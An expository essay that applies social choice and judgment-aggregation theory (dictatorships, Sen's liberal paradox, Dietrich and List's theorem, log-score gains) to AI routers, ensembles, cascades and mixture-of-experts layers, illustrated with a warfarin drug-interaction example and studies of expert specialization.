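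The match requires a single draw for the whole answer. An ensemble that averages next-token probabilities behaves as if it held a new lottery for every token, so its results differ from those of a linear pool of whole answers. Rewording a request can change which component a router picks. It cannot change the odds of a lottery, but the user can ask again. With equal odds, five attempts give an 87% chance of reaching C at least once, whereas a deterministic router sends the same request to the same component every time.

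In an oligarchy, the system follows a group when all its members agree, and each member can block a result it opposes. For example, a system that releases an answer only if A and B both approve it is an oligarchy of two. The veto effect gives members of a logarithmic pool a similar power to block results.

A serial dictatorship puts the members in a fixed order. The first member chooses, the second decides only among the options the first is indifferent between, and so on down the list. This rule fills the gap in Arrow's definition and looks much like a cascade.

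### Four hard cases

A hard router that reads only the request fits the definition of a dictatorship exactly, since the models it passes over never run. In a conversation, the input from the second turn on includes earlier replies, so one model's reply may affect both which model is chosen next and what that model writes. The conversation as a whole therefore has no dictator, even though each turn does. A backup model is also a small exception, because whether it answers depends on whether the chosen model fails.

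Top-k gating keeps the k components with the highest scores. If k is 2, the gate might give component A a weight of 0.7 and component B a weight of 0.3. A linear pool of their distributions has no dictator, because a change in either one changes the result. It is not an oligarchy either, since neither component can block an answer that the other favours. But if A and B each vote yes or no and the system follows the weighted majority, A wins every vote, and the system is a context-dependent dictatorship even though it runs both models. With three components weighted 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, any two can outvote the third, so there is no dictator. In a language model's expert layers, the experts supply vectors instead of answers, so even a top-one gate would give an expert control over only one step of the calculation.

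A cascade in which the first model decides by its own confidence does not fit the definition. Suppose A keeps a question when its confidence is at least 0.8 and otherwise passes it to B. On the same request, A's "No" stands if its confidence is 0.81 but B's answer stands if A's confidence is 0.79, so the choice depends on A's output as well as on the input. A still has a great deal of power, because any answer it gives with enough confidence stands. B is also less constrained than the second member of a serial dictatorship, who must choose among the top member's favourites, because B can give even the answer that A rated least likely. If the system instead predicts A's confidence from the request alone, before A runs, the cascade becomes a router and fits the definition.

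The aggregator in a mixture-of-agents writes every final reply, but this alone does not make it a dictator, because the reply may depend on the proposers' drafts. Otherwise, anyone who signs off a text after taking advice would count as a dictator. The aggregator is a dictator if, whatever the proposers write, its reply matches what it would have written from the request alone. In that case, running the proposers wastes computing time. Wang and colleagues found higher win rates with more drafts, which shows that their aggregator did not ignore them. Experiments can measure the proposers' influence, but no rule of the system guarantees it, because it depends on how the aggregator responds to the drafts.

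### The power to appoint

Under a context-dependent dictatorship, the gate selects which component answers, and the selected component determines what the answer says. The gate's influence therefore depends on how much the components differ. If A and B have a harm probability of 0.001 and C has one of 0.9, picking C raises the user's risk 900-fold. If all three are at 0.001, the choice doesn't affect that risk. A gate that could predict the components' replies perfectly would in effect be choosing among their answers.

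A specialist has complete control over the requests routed to it and none over the rest. A component that receives 2% of the traffic may receive most of the medical questions, so its share of requests is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Dividing the questions among specialists can also produce results that every specialist would reject, which underlies the expert-rights paradox.

Other people also influence which component is chosen. The operator decides which models are on the list and, in a router like that of Xue and colleagues, how much cost counts against quality. A user who rewords a question may change which component receives it. Dietrich and List discuss a related weakness in opinion pooling, where whoever sets the agenda can sway the group's view of one event by adding or removing other events. They defend eventwise independence partly because it prevents this. A context-dependent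 dictatorship satisfies that axiom on each request, so it prevents this manipulation too, but it doesn't stop someone from influencing the result by changing the request or the list of components.

### When components gain from being combined

A component whose answers never reach the user has lost all control over the replies, but it may still favour them. Lee and colleagues propose measuring how much it does by treating each component as an agent whose probability distribution over outcomes expresses its goals, an idea from active inference, a theory in neuroscience. On this view, an agent that gives an outcome a high probability also tends to bring it about. The value of outcome y to component i is its log score, log pᵢ(y). They choose this measure because language models are trained to maximise the log-probability of their training text.

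If the system's distribution is P, component i's gain from being part of the system is

Gᵢ = the sum over y of P(y) log pᵢ(y) − the sum over y of pᵢ(y) log pᵢ(y).

There is unanimous benefit if no component's gain is negative, and strict unanimous benefit if every gain is positive. The gain can also be written as

Gᵢ = H(pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ pᵢ),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. A component can therefore gain only if the system's distribution is less spread out than its own.

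The first impossibility result follows from this. A linear pool has higher entropy than the weighted average of its members' entropies, unless the members are identical, and the divergences are never negative. The weighted sum of the gains is therefore negative, so at least one member loses. Lee and colleagues explain the result through random dictatorship, correctly noting that a member with strongly opposed preferences can greatly harm the others if the lottery picks it. But the proof doesn't require opposed preferences, and also applies to members that agree on the best answer and differ only in how strongly they favour it.

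With two outcomes, the logarithmic pool does no better. If component i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, then

Gᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ ÷ (1 − xᵢ)).

The pooled x always lies between the two components' figures. If both figures are on the same side of one half, the component whose figure is further from one half loses and the other gains. If they are on opposite sides, both lose.

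If p₁ = (0.6, 0.4) and p₂ = (0.9, 0.1), an equal-weight linear pool gives (0.75, 0.25). With natural logarithms, the component at 0.6 gains 0.06 and the one at 0.9 loses 0.33. If p₂ gets all the weight instead, the component at 0.6 gains 0.3 × log 1.5, or about 0.12, and the one at 0.9 neither gains nor loses, because the system's distribution is the same as its own.

The impossibility theorem for linear pools therefore holds only if every weight is positive. Lee and colleagues include this condition in the version they prove in their appendix but not in the one in their main text. The only exception is top-one gating, where the proof fails because the gain of 0.12 is multiplied by zero in the weighted sum.

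Over many requests, a router that acts as a context-dependent dictatorship can benefit every component on average, although the chosen component gains nothing on the requests it decides. Suppose half the requests are medical and half are about programming, each with two possible answers. On medical requests, A gives the first answer probability 0.9 and B gives it 0.6. On programming requests, these figures are reversed. If the router always picks the component at 0.9, A's score is unchanged on medical requests and rises by 0.12 on programming requests, while B's rises by 0.12 on medical requests and is unchanged on programming requests. Each component therefore gains about 0.06 on average. No linear pool with fixed positive weights can achieve this, because the weighted sum of the components' gains is negative on every request. A router that always picked the component at 0.6 would lower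 each component's average score by about 0.33.

With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit every member on a single request. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which all members favour the same answer, but each has its own second choice, to which the others give very low probability. The table applies their construction to the warfarin question, with equal weights for A and B.

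| What the system does | "No" | "Ask your pharmacist" | "Ask your doctor" | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A answers | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0 | −0.46 |
| B answers | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −0.46 | 0 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Always "No" | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.23 | +0.23 |

The linear pool gives each component the average of its results under A's rule and under B's, as a random dictatorship would. Under the logarithmic pool, each component loses most of its second choice, but the other's second choice, which it rates far lower, stays rare. Lee and colleagues prove that this type of construction works for any weights, provided that no single component has all the weight. They also prove that some sets of components are so incompatible that at least one member loses under every choice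 of positive weights.

### What the log score leaves out

The last row of the table shows a problem with the measure. A would do better by its own log score if the system always answered "No" than if A pooled with B. Setting A's sampling temperature to zero would have the same effect without B, because A would then always give its most likely answer. Much of what the measure counts as a benefit of cooperation therefore comes from being less random.

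Forecasters value the log score because it rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes p₁ gets the best expected score by reporting p₁. In forecasting, the forecaster chooses the report and the world produces the outcomes. In the framework of Lee and colleagues, however, the score stays fixed at log p₁ while the distribution that produces the outcomes changes. The best such distribution puts all its probability on the component's most probable answer, so nearly every component would score higher under a distribution other than its own.

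Lee and colleagues use the softmax function to turn utilities into distributions. An agent that chooses this way acts as if it valued variety as well as utility, so the natural measure of its welfare adds the entropy of P to the expected log score. The gain then reduces to −KL(P ‖ pᵢ), which is never positive, so no component could gain from any change in its distribution. A and B, for example, would each lose about 0.08 under the logarithmic pool. Unanimous benefit is therefore possible only if the measure leaves out variety, and the training objective does not determine whether it should.

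The measure also doesn't account for safety. If the first outcome in the example with 0.6 and 0.9 is harmful, the component at 0.6 still gains 0.12 when the one at 0.9 takes over, even though the probability of harm rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Unanimous benefit shows that the components are compatible by their own standards, but a user needs a separate argument that those standards are good.

### Garrabrant's case for geometric averaging

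Another argument for geometric averages starts from utilities. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) considers how to combine several people's preferences when their utilities have no common unit. A person's preferences do not determine the zero point or scale of their utility function. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by a billion does not change their preferences, but it lets that person dominate any sum. If the group instead maximises its lowest utility, everyone's effort goes to helping a person whose utilities are all tiny.

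Garrabrant's proposal is to maximise the product

U₁^w₁ × U₂^w₂ × … × Uₙ^wₙ,

where Uᵢ is the utility that person i can expect, measured from an agreed zero point. Changing one person's scale multiplies the product by the same factor for every option, so the choice stays the same. This is a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the gains from an agreement. Garrabrant also shows that, if everyone's scale is set so that the chosen option is worth 1 to each of them, it has both the highest weighted sum and the highest minimum. At a value of 1 the logarithm has a slope of 1, so any small change that increased the weighted sum would also increase the logarithm of the product, which is already as large as it can be.

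*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* is about people, but the same reasoning extends to the parts of one agent. *unpacking geometric rationality*, an essay from 2025, builds an agent out of smaller agents that bargain in this way. Suppose A and B each want a different answer, worth 1 to its supporter and 0 to the other, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A weighted sum always picks A's answer, so A is a dictator. The weighted product of their expected utilities is largest when the system gives A's answer 60% of the time and B's 40%, which is a random dictatorship. Geometric averaging of utilities therefore leads to the linear pool here, whereas the logarithmic pool geometrically averages the probabilities of each answer. If there is also a compromise answer worth 0.7 to both, the product rule chooses it over this random choice.

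Bargaining over all requests at once can produce a router. Suppose component A values control over medical requests at 0.9 and over programming requests at 0.1, and component B's values are the reverse. A fair lottery on every request is worth 0.5 to each, while giving each component control of the field it values more is worth 0.9 to each. With equal weights, the product rule therefore ranks this context-dependent dictatorship above the lottery.

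The main objection is that the rule violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that a preference between two options should not change when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Garrabrant accepts this and rejects the axiom. *unpacking geometric rationality* retells Garrabrant's example of a couple who would choose Boston, which the husband prefers, over Atlanta, which the wife prefers. When a move to San Francisco that would delight the husband becomes possible, they agree to be fair to the wife by choosing Atlanta if San Francisco falls through. If it does, they have to remember the agreement, or they would pay to switch back to Boston. A system that bargained like this would need a record of its earlier options, and a gate that reads only the current request has no such record.

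The zero point causes further problems. Two losses multiplied together make a positive number, so the rule has to exclude any option that leaves a member worse off than it would be without an agreement. With more than two members, according to the essay, that fallback is unclear because some of them might cooperate without the rest. In the comments on Garrabrant's article, Caspar Oesterheld asked whether Garrabrant had shown that only the Nash solution reconciles the two ideals. Garrabrant withdrew the original claim and proved uniqueness for the case where everyone ends up with the same utility. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that people do not have utility functions, and that assigning them one is a modelling choice on which reasonable people can differ.

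In *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, Harwood recommends the geometric average for a different purpose, weighing the uncertain results of a single decision. Garrabrant's version is based on fairness between the parties, but an engineer may not want to be fair to every component. Suppose A and B want the system to answer "No" to the warfarin question, C wants it to answer "Yes", and all three have equal weight. Summing their utilities on a common scale gives "No" every time, while the product rule gives "Yes", the dangerous answer, one time in three.

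## Giving each expert authority over its own questions

A context-dependent dictatorship lets a single component settle each question. If the questions are unrelated, the worst result is a wrong answer to one of them. If they are linked, the answers of two specialists, each deciding their own question, can together imply something that both reject. Economists first encountered this conflict in a puzzle about personal freedom.

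### Sen's liberal paradox

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen showed that a society cannot always both let people decide private matters for themselves and follow every preference they all share. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people called Lewd and Prude. Prude most wants nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it.

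Whether Lewd or nobody reads the book is Lewd's business, so society ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Whether Prude or nobody reads it is Prude's business, so society ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so society ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, it ranks another one higher.

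### The climate committee

Dietrich and List, in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (2004, published in 2008), extended the paradox from preferences to judgments about what is true. They imagine a committee that must judge three propositions: carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold; if they are above it, there will be global warming; and there will be global warming. Half the members are experts on emissions and decide the first proposition. The other half are experts on the link between emissions and warming and decide the second. The committee must also accept any judgment that all its members share.

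| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, there will be warming | There will be warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | True | False | False |
| Experts on the link | False | True | False |
| Committee | True | True | False |

Every member is consistent. The experts on emissions think the threshold doesn't matter, and the experts on the link think emissions haven't reached it, so all of them reject the claim about warming. The committee accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. To become consistent, it must either overrule one group of experts in their own field or overrule every member on the conclusion.

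In standard logic, "if a, then b" is true whenever a is false, so the second group might accept the link only because it thinks emissions are low. The three propositions also conflict in logics where "if" expresses a real connection, so the example doesn't depend on this rule.

### The theorem

The general result concerns an agenda, which is a list of propositions and their negations. Each member accepts some of them, and a rule F turns the members' judgments into the group's. Write Jᵢ for the set of propositions that member i accepts. Member i is decisive on a set of propositions Y if

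F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ∩ Y = Jᵢ ∩ Y

for all the judgments that the members might hold. In words, within Y the group accepts exactly what member i accepts. Dietrich and List look for a rule with three properties:

- Universal domain: the rule covers every combination of individual judgments, provided that each member's judgments are complete and consistent.
- Minimal rights: at least two members are each decisive on at least one proposition and its negation.
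- The unanimity principle: the group accepts whatever every member accepts.

Whether such a rule exists depends on how the propositions are logically related. Two propositions p and q are conditionally dependent if we can pick p or its negation, and q or its negation, so that some further propositions on the agenda are compatible with each pick alone but not with both together. In the committee's case, "there will be no warming" is compatible with high emissions and with the link, but not with both. An agenda is connected if every two of its propositions are conditionally dependent.

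The theorem states that, on a connected agenda, no rule with all three properties always gives the group consistent judgments. On any other agenda, such a rule exists.

The proof follows the same pattern as the committee. Suppose one member is decisive on p and another on q. Since the agenda is connected, there is a set Y that is compatible with p and with q separately but not with both together (swapping in a negation if necessary). Let the first member accept p and everything in Y, let the second accept q and everything in Y, and let each of the others side with one of the two. By universal domain, the rule must handle this case. The group must then accept p by the first member's right, q by the second's, and everything in Y by unanimity, which is a contradiction.

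The result is hard to avoid by weakening the rights slightly. Dietrich and List prove that it also holds for rights that belong to subgroups and take effect only when the whole subgroup agrees. If the group must also reach a verdict on every proposition, the conflict remains even when each expert can only veto answers in its own field. The entire agenda doesn't have to be connected, as long as the two experts' propositions depend on each other.

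A single dictator over the whole agenda avoids this contradiction, because the group then adopts one member's consistent judgments. The contradiction can arise only when at least two members have authority, as in a system of specialists.

### Two questions, two models

Dietrich and List wrote about committees and societies, so applying their theorem to a router is an inference. Suppose a user who takes warfarin has a packet of cold tablets and asks "What is in these tablets?" and "Is paracetamol safe with warfarin?" The router sends the first question to model A, which is better at questions about products, and the second to model B, which is better at questions about drug interactions.

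| | The tablets contain only paracetamol | Paracetamol is safe for this user | The tablets are safe for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | True | False | False |
| Model B | False | True | False |
| Answer the user gets | True (from A) | True (from B) | Not asked |

Model A would rate paracetamol as risky because regular doses can strengthen warfarin's effect. Model B would rate the tablets as risky because they also contain an anti-inflammatory. The user sees neither objection and concludes that the tablets are safe, although either model would have answered that they are not.

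If the user does ask it, the router still follows the unanimity principle, because whichever model it picks answers "no". But the user now has three answers that cannot all be true. A router that handles every question separately accepts any combination of answers from the models, gives each specialist full control over its own questions and never contradicts a unanimous verdict. By the theorem, its answers cannot always be consistent. A system that worked out the third answer from the first two would be consistent, but it would overrule both models.

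Inconsistent answers are a problem even if a router holds no beliefs, because the user sees one assistant and has every reason to combine its answers. Unanimous benefit would not reveal the problem, since the log score is computed for each answer separately and does not measure whether the answers fit together.

### Probabilities and classifications

Herzberg (2017), in *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity*, proves that the paradox also holds for probabilistic opinion pooling. Using components that supply probabilities therefore doesn't avoid it, though it does avoid some other impossibility results. The proof should be read with Herzberg's 2021 *Corrigendum* to the article.

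In the tablets example, suppose A gives "only paracetamol" a probability of 0.95 and B gives "paracetamol is safe" 0.95. Each gives the other's proposition 0.05, and both give "the tablets are safe" 0.05. If the system adopts each specialist's figure, both premises hold with probability at least 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90, so the tablets must be safe with at least that probability, although both models put it at 0.05. An equal-weight linear pool gives the three propositions 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05. These probabilities are coherent and preserve the figure the models share, but the specialists lose their authority because the pool uses the same weights for every proposition.

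A similar result applies to sorting tasks in which every category must contain at least one object. Fioravanti (2024), in *Expert Classification Aggregation*, proves that no rule can both respect unanimous classifications and give two members even minimal authority, where each decides whether one particular object goes into one particular category.

Suppose two models sort three security alerts, x, y and z, into "urgent" and "routine", and each category must contain at least one alert. The first model has authority over x and rates only y urgent. The second has authority over y and rates only x urgent. The first model's rating therefore makes x routine, the second's makes y routine, and unanimity makes z routine. This leaves no urgent alerts, even though each model rated one urgent. The only way to fill the category while respecting both models' authority is to call z urgent, which neither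 model did.

When there are as many objects as categories, two members can't each have authority over one object, even if unanimity isn't required. If x and y were the only alerts, both would be classed as routine, leaving the urgent category empty. Fioravanti also shows that two members can never each control what enters a category, however many objects and categories there are. These results depend on the ban on empty categories. A triage system that can report "nothing urgent today" avoids this contradiction, though it could still overlook an alert that one of its models flagged.

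### When the conflict disappears

Dietrich and List look for ways out by relaxing one requirement at a time. The first is to limit the combinations of judgments that can arise. It is enough for one member to defer to all the others in their own fields. If A adopts B's view of paracetamol, A's judgments include each member's view on the questions that member has the right to decide, along with everything on which the two agree. These judgments are also consistent, so the group can adopt them.

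Agnosticism works similarly. An agnostic member holds no view that could clash with what the others decide in their fields. A would accept "only paracetamol" but leave open whether paracetamol is safe, and therefore whether the tablets are safe, so the "no" would no longer be unanimous. As with deference, one such member is enough, but this time the rights must be compatible with each other, and the group may have to leave some questions unanswered.

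A router has no built-in mechanism for either attitude. The models it passes over do not run, and a general-purpose model usually gives an opinion on both tablets and drug interactions. Something like deference can happen within a conversation, where each model reads the earlier replies, but not across separate conversations. If A gets the third question after the other two have been answered, it may accept B's answer about paracetamol and conclude that the tablets are safe. But A might just as easily defer to a model that knows less than it does, and the outcome may depend on the order of the questions.

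The second way out is to assign authority only over unconnected questions. Dietrich and List compare this to people who each live on their own desert island, and think such cases are rare. A router comes close to this when it has one model translate a poem and another explain a tax form. However, topic labels are a poor guide to which questions are unconnected. A request for a program that calculates warfarin doses, for example, involves both medicine and programming.

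Kretz (2024), in *Essays on Individual and Collective Decision Making*, gives a general test for whether a set of rights is consistent. It concerns sets of answers that contradict each other but would be consistent if any one were removed. The rights are consistent exactly when, for every such set, however we choose one group with the right to force each answer, the chosen groups share at least one member. All the rights could take effect at once only if that member held contradictory views, which a consistent member never does. Kretz treats unanimity as a right of the whole group, so Dietrich and List's result becomes a special case.

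For the tablets, the contradictory answers are "only paracetamol", which A can force, "paracetamol is safe", which B can force, and "the tablets are not safe", which A and B can force together. No model belongs to all three groups. If A answered both questions, it would belong to all three and the conflict would disappear. A router that chooses once per conversation therefore avoids the conflict within that conversation, though A may answer the second question less well than B. A router that chooses again at every turn, like the router of Xue and colleagues, does not avoid it.

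Letting all the models vote on each question does not solve the problem. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) describes a well-known case with three judges. The plaintiff should win if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no contract, and the third finds both. A majority accepts each premise, yet a majority rejects the plaintiff's claim. With three premises, voting on each one can overrule every judge. If each judge rejects a different premise, every premise passes two to one, although all three judges reject the conclusion. Kretz describes a hiring committee with the same structure, in which pairs of departments can each insist on one of three qualifications, but no candidate has all three.

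Rights that work in only one direction are more promising. Suppose A can force the answer "these tablets contain something else" and B can force "paracetamol is not safe", but neither alone can force the reassuring answer. Then only A and B together can force any of the three conflicting answers, so the rights pass Kretz's test. Fioravanti finds a similar solution for classification, where an expert's decision to put an object into a category is binding but a decision to keep it out is not. But one-sided rights fail in Sen's example, where Lewd and Prude each use their right in only one direction and the circle still appears.

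Dietrich and List also consider rights that lapse when they conflict with other rights or with a unanimous judgment. To apply such a rule, a router would have to detect that two questions are linked, run several models on the conclusion and compare the results, which would lose much of the saving from running only one model.

### Whether a unanimous verdict deserves respect

The remaining option is to keep the experts' rights and overrule the unanimous verdict. Dietrich and List treat the choice as a question of values when the rights protect personal freedoms. When the rights are based on expertise, the choice depends mostly on which rule finds the truth more often. Dietrich and List leave that open because it depends on how competent the members are and whether their errors are related.

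A calculation shows how much competence matters. Suppose each premise about the tablets is as likely to be true as false, the tablets are safe exactly when both are true, and all errors are independent. Each model is right 95% of the time in its own field and 70% of the time in the other's. The pattern in the table then arises in about 2.6% of cases, and in those cases the tablets are safe with probability 0.79. Usually, each model is right in its own field and rejects the conclusion because it has made a mistake in the other's.

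If the models are right 90% of the time outside their fields, the pattern falls to about 0.5% of cases, and the probability that the tablets are safe drops to 0.46. The break-even point is about 89%. Expert authority therefore makes most sense when the specialists differ widely in what they know. When a router chooses between similar general-purpose models, a verdict they all share is more likely to be right than the conclusion the user would draw from their separate answers.

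The choice may also depend on how much harm an error would do. A 79% chance that the tablets are safe leaves a 21% chance that they are not, a risk most people on warfarin would want to know about before taking one. Kretz compares voting on two premises with voting directly on a conclusion that is true only if both premises are. In the examples with independent voters, voting on the premises is more reliable when both are true but less reliable when at least one is false. For the tablets, a false premise is the dangerous case, which is a reason to ask the models directly whether the tablets are safe.

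Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share errors. Suppose each model answers "not safe" for 20% of safe tablets and 90% of unsafe ones, and that safe and unsafe tablets are equally common. If the models' errors are independent and both answer "not safe", the tablet is 95% likely to be unsafe. If the second model always repeats the first one's errors, the probability is 82%, the same as for one model alone. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, argues that a majority of experts is not necessarily authoritative even if they are equally competent, judge independently and all rely on the same source. Models that learned from much of the same text may not even judge independently.

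But shared errors about the premises do not produce the paradox. If both models wrongly believe that the tablets contain an anti-inflammatory, A's answer to the first question reflects that error, and the user never reaches the conclusion that both models reject. The paradox requires the models to disagree about each premise. Both then answer "no" for different reasons, and each reason contradicts the answer of the model with more expertise on that point.

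Models may instead share an error about the conclusion itself. Two models may both answer "no" because their training made them cautious about any question that mentions warfarin, whatever the tablets contain. Asking each model about the premises as well can help detect this. If a model accepts that the tablets contain only paracetamol and that paracetamol is safe for the user, but still answers that the tablets are unsafe, its "no" adds little evidence about these tablets.

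## Expert layers inside a single language model

The experts in a sparse expert layer are parts of one model, unlike the specialists in the tablets example, which were complete models that could each have answered the user alone. The gate chooses among the experts again for every token in every layer. The name "expert" suggests that one handles medicine and another handles law. If that were right, a single language model would contain something close to a context-dependent dictatorship.

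### How an expert layer works

A language model updates each token's hidden vector twice per layer. Attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "ibuprofen" can reflect an earlier mention of warfarin. A feed-forward network then updates each token's vector separately. A sparse expert layer replaces this single network with many feed-forward networks, called experts.

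The gate begins by giving every expert a score. In most models it multiplies the hidden vector x by a matrix with one row per expert. The softmax function turns the N scores, s₁ to s_N, into weights:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N)).

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest weights and outputs

y = the sum of gᵢ × Eᵢ(x) over the k selected experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the vector that expert i computes from x. The model adds y to the hidden vector and passes the result to the next layer.

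Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the first two experts run and the layer outputs 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x). The third expert contributes nothing, although its weight is more than a third of the second's. Some models rescale the remaining weights to add up to one, here to 0.73 and 0.27. An expert layer therefore selects experts first and then blends their output vectors. Unlike probability distributions, these vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel each other out.

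Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B model has 48 expert layers, each with 128 experts, and eight experts per layer run for each token. Each layer has more than a trillion possible sets of eight. Writing a 200-token reply takes 76,800 expert runs.

### Load balancing and shared experts

Without some correction, training tends to end with the gate sending nearly all inputs to a few experts. As in the 1991 mixture of experts, those that do well early are chosen more often and improve further, while the others hardly learn. Developers usually counter this with a load-balancing term in the training loss that grows when the gate uses the experts unevenly. DeepSeek instead relies mainly on adjusting the scores used to rank the experts, raising them for underused experts and lowering them for overused ones. It also uses a small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

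Because of load balancing, the gate's choices do not simply reflect which expert is best for a token. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that load balancing can even work against specialisation by subject. A small training batch contains few texts and therefore few subjects, so using all the experts equally spreads each subject over many of them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, derive a related effect from a simplified model in which every hidden vector is the sum of a shared part and an individual part. In this model, load balancing trains the gate to ignore the shared part, which in a batch of medical texts may include the fact that they are about medicine.

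Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token. These are meant to handle what all texts need, such as common grammar, so that the other experts can specialise.

### The last layer as a logarithmic pool

Only in the last layer do the experts' vectors feed directly into the probabilities. After that layer, the model multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, which gives the logits. Multiplying a sum of vectors by a matrix is the same as multiplying each vector and adding the results. If we ignore a normalisation step for the moment, each expert therefore adds its own amount, aᵢ(t), to the logit of token t:

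logit(t) = a₀(t) + g₁ a₁(t) + … + g_k a_k(t).

The term a₀(t) comes from everything the hidden vector already contained. As in an ensemble that combines logits, the sum becomes a product of probabilities:

P(t) = q₀(t) × q₁(t)^g₁ × … × q_k(t)^g_k ÷ Z,

where qᵢ is the distribution that aᵢ would give by itself. This has the form of a logarithmic pool with an additional member, q₀. Since q₀ has an exponent of 1, the exponents add up to more than one, and the rule lies somewhere between a logarithmic pool and a plain product.

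Suppose that q₀ gives "No" and "Yes" equal probability. Expert 1 has a weight of 0.7 and contributes 2 to the logit of "No", while expert 2 has a weight of 0.3 and contributes 6 to the logit of "Yes". After weighting, "No" gains 1.4 and "Yes" gains 1.8, so "Yes" gets a probability of 0.60. A linear pool of the two experts' distributions would have given "No" a probability of 0.62. Expert 2 has more influence despite its smaller weight because it produced a larger vector, so the gate's weights are an unreliable measure of influence.

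Before the final multiplication, the normalisation step divides the hidden vector by a measure of its overall size, which depends on every expert's output. For this reason, *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) treats the experts' contributions to the logits as only approximately additive. An expert that produced a large vector unrelated to either "Yes" or "No" would shrink both logits and bring the two probabilities closer together.

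This reading does not work for earlier layers. Their output goes into further attention steps, gates and experts, so an expert in layer 5 can change which experts run in layer 6. Researchers can still multiply an early vector by the final matrix to see which words it would make more likely, but Herbst and colleagues note that the results are noisy, because early layers mostly build features for later ones. Most of the network has no probabilities to pool, so the axioms for pooling rules do not apply there.

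### The standing committee

Researchers can test whether each expert handles its own subject by recording which experts the gate selects. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains, such as physics, the humanities, and business and law. For each question they recorded the gate's weights at the last token, then averaged them over each domain.

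The highest-weighted experts were largely the same in every domain. The researchers compared the k highest-weighted experts of each pair of domains by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average was about 0.87 in all three models, whereas random sets would score below 0.1. Two sets of eight that share seven members have a similarity of 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78, so most pairs of domains must have had at least seven of their eight experts in common.

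Wang, Xu and colleagues call the core of these experts a standing committee. To qualify, an expert must be among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, and no other candidate may beat it on both average rank and steadiness of rank. In the nine layers they highlight, the committees have two to five members and receive between 30% and 70.5% of the gate's weight. The highest share goes to four of the 64 selectable experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where a committee formed even though the model also has two shared experts.

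Results across all layers are more mixed. Some committees consist of a single expert, and the lowest share of the weight that a committee gets is 14%. In OLMoE the committee never gets more than 44%, so other experts get most of the weight. A case study of individual tokens suggests a division of labour. Words such as "the", "in" and "which" went to the same committee members in several domains, while technical terms went to many different experts.

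To test whether the committee matters, the researchers disabled it in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time, rescaled the remaining weights and reran MMLU.

| Layer | Experts disabled | Their share of the weight | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 52% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 | 24% | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 2 | 35% | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

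Losing a single expert in layer 10 cut accuracy by three quarters. Most of the lost correct answers became missing answers, while the share of wrong answers hardly changed. With layer 26 disabled, only about 5% of the answers given were correct, compared with the quarter expected from guessing among four options. The model seems to have lost something more basic than subject knowledge, perhaps the ability to name an option in the expected format.

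The test also has no proper control. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare the result with that of disabling randomly chosen experts, or equally active ones outside the committee. Disabling any experts that carry a quarter to a half of a layer's weight might do similar damage. They also ran this test on only one of the three models.

Taking the weights from the last token is another weakness. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way, for example with "Answer:". If these prompts did, the study compared the nine domains where they look most alike. A shared ending could also explain how a few experts can dominate in models trained with load balancing. Balancing applies to all the tokens in a batch, so an expert can dominate one kind of token and be idle for most others.

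The researchers also ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages and again found committees of one to four experts, with 12% to 66% of the weight. Small committees are therefore not a product of the multiple-choice format. But of the 28 committee members in the 14 layers listed for web text, only eight also belonged to the same layer's committee on MMLU. In six of the layers, the two committees had no member in common. Chance would produce about one match in total, so membership does carry over to some extent, but the committees are much less permanent than their name implies.

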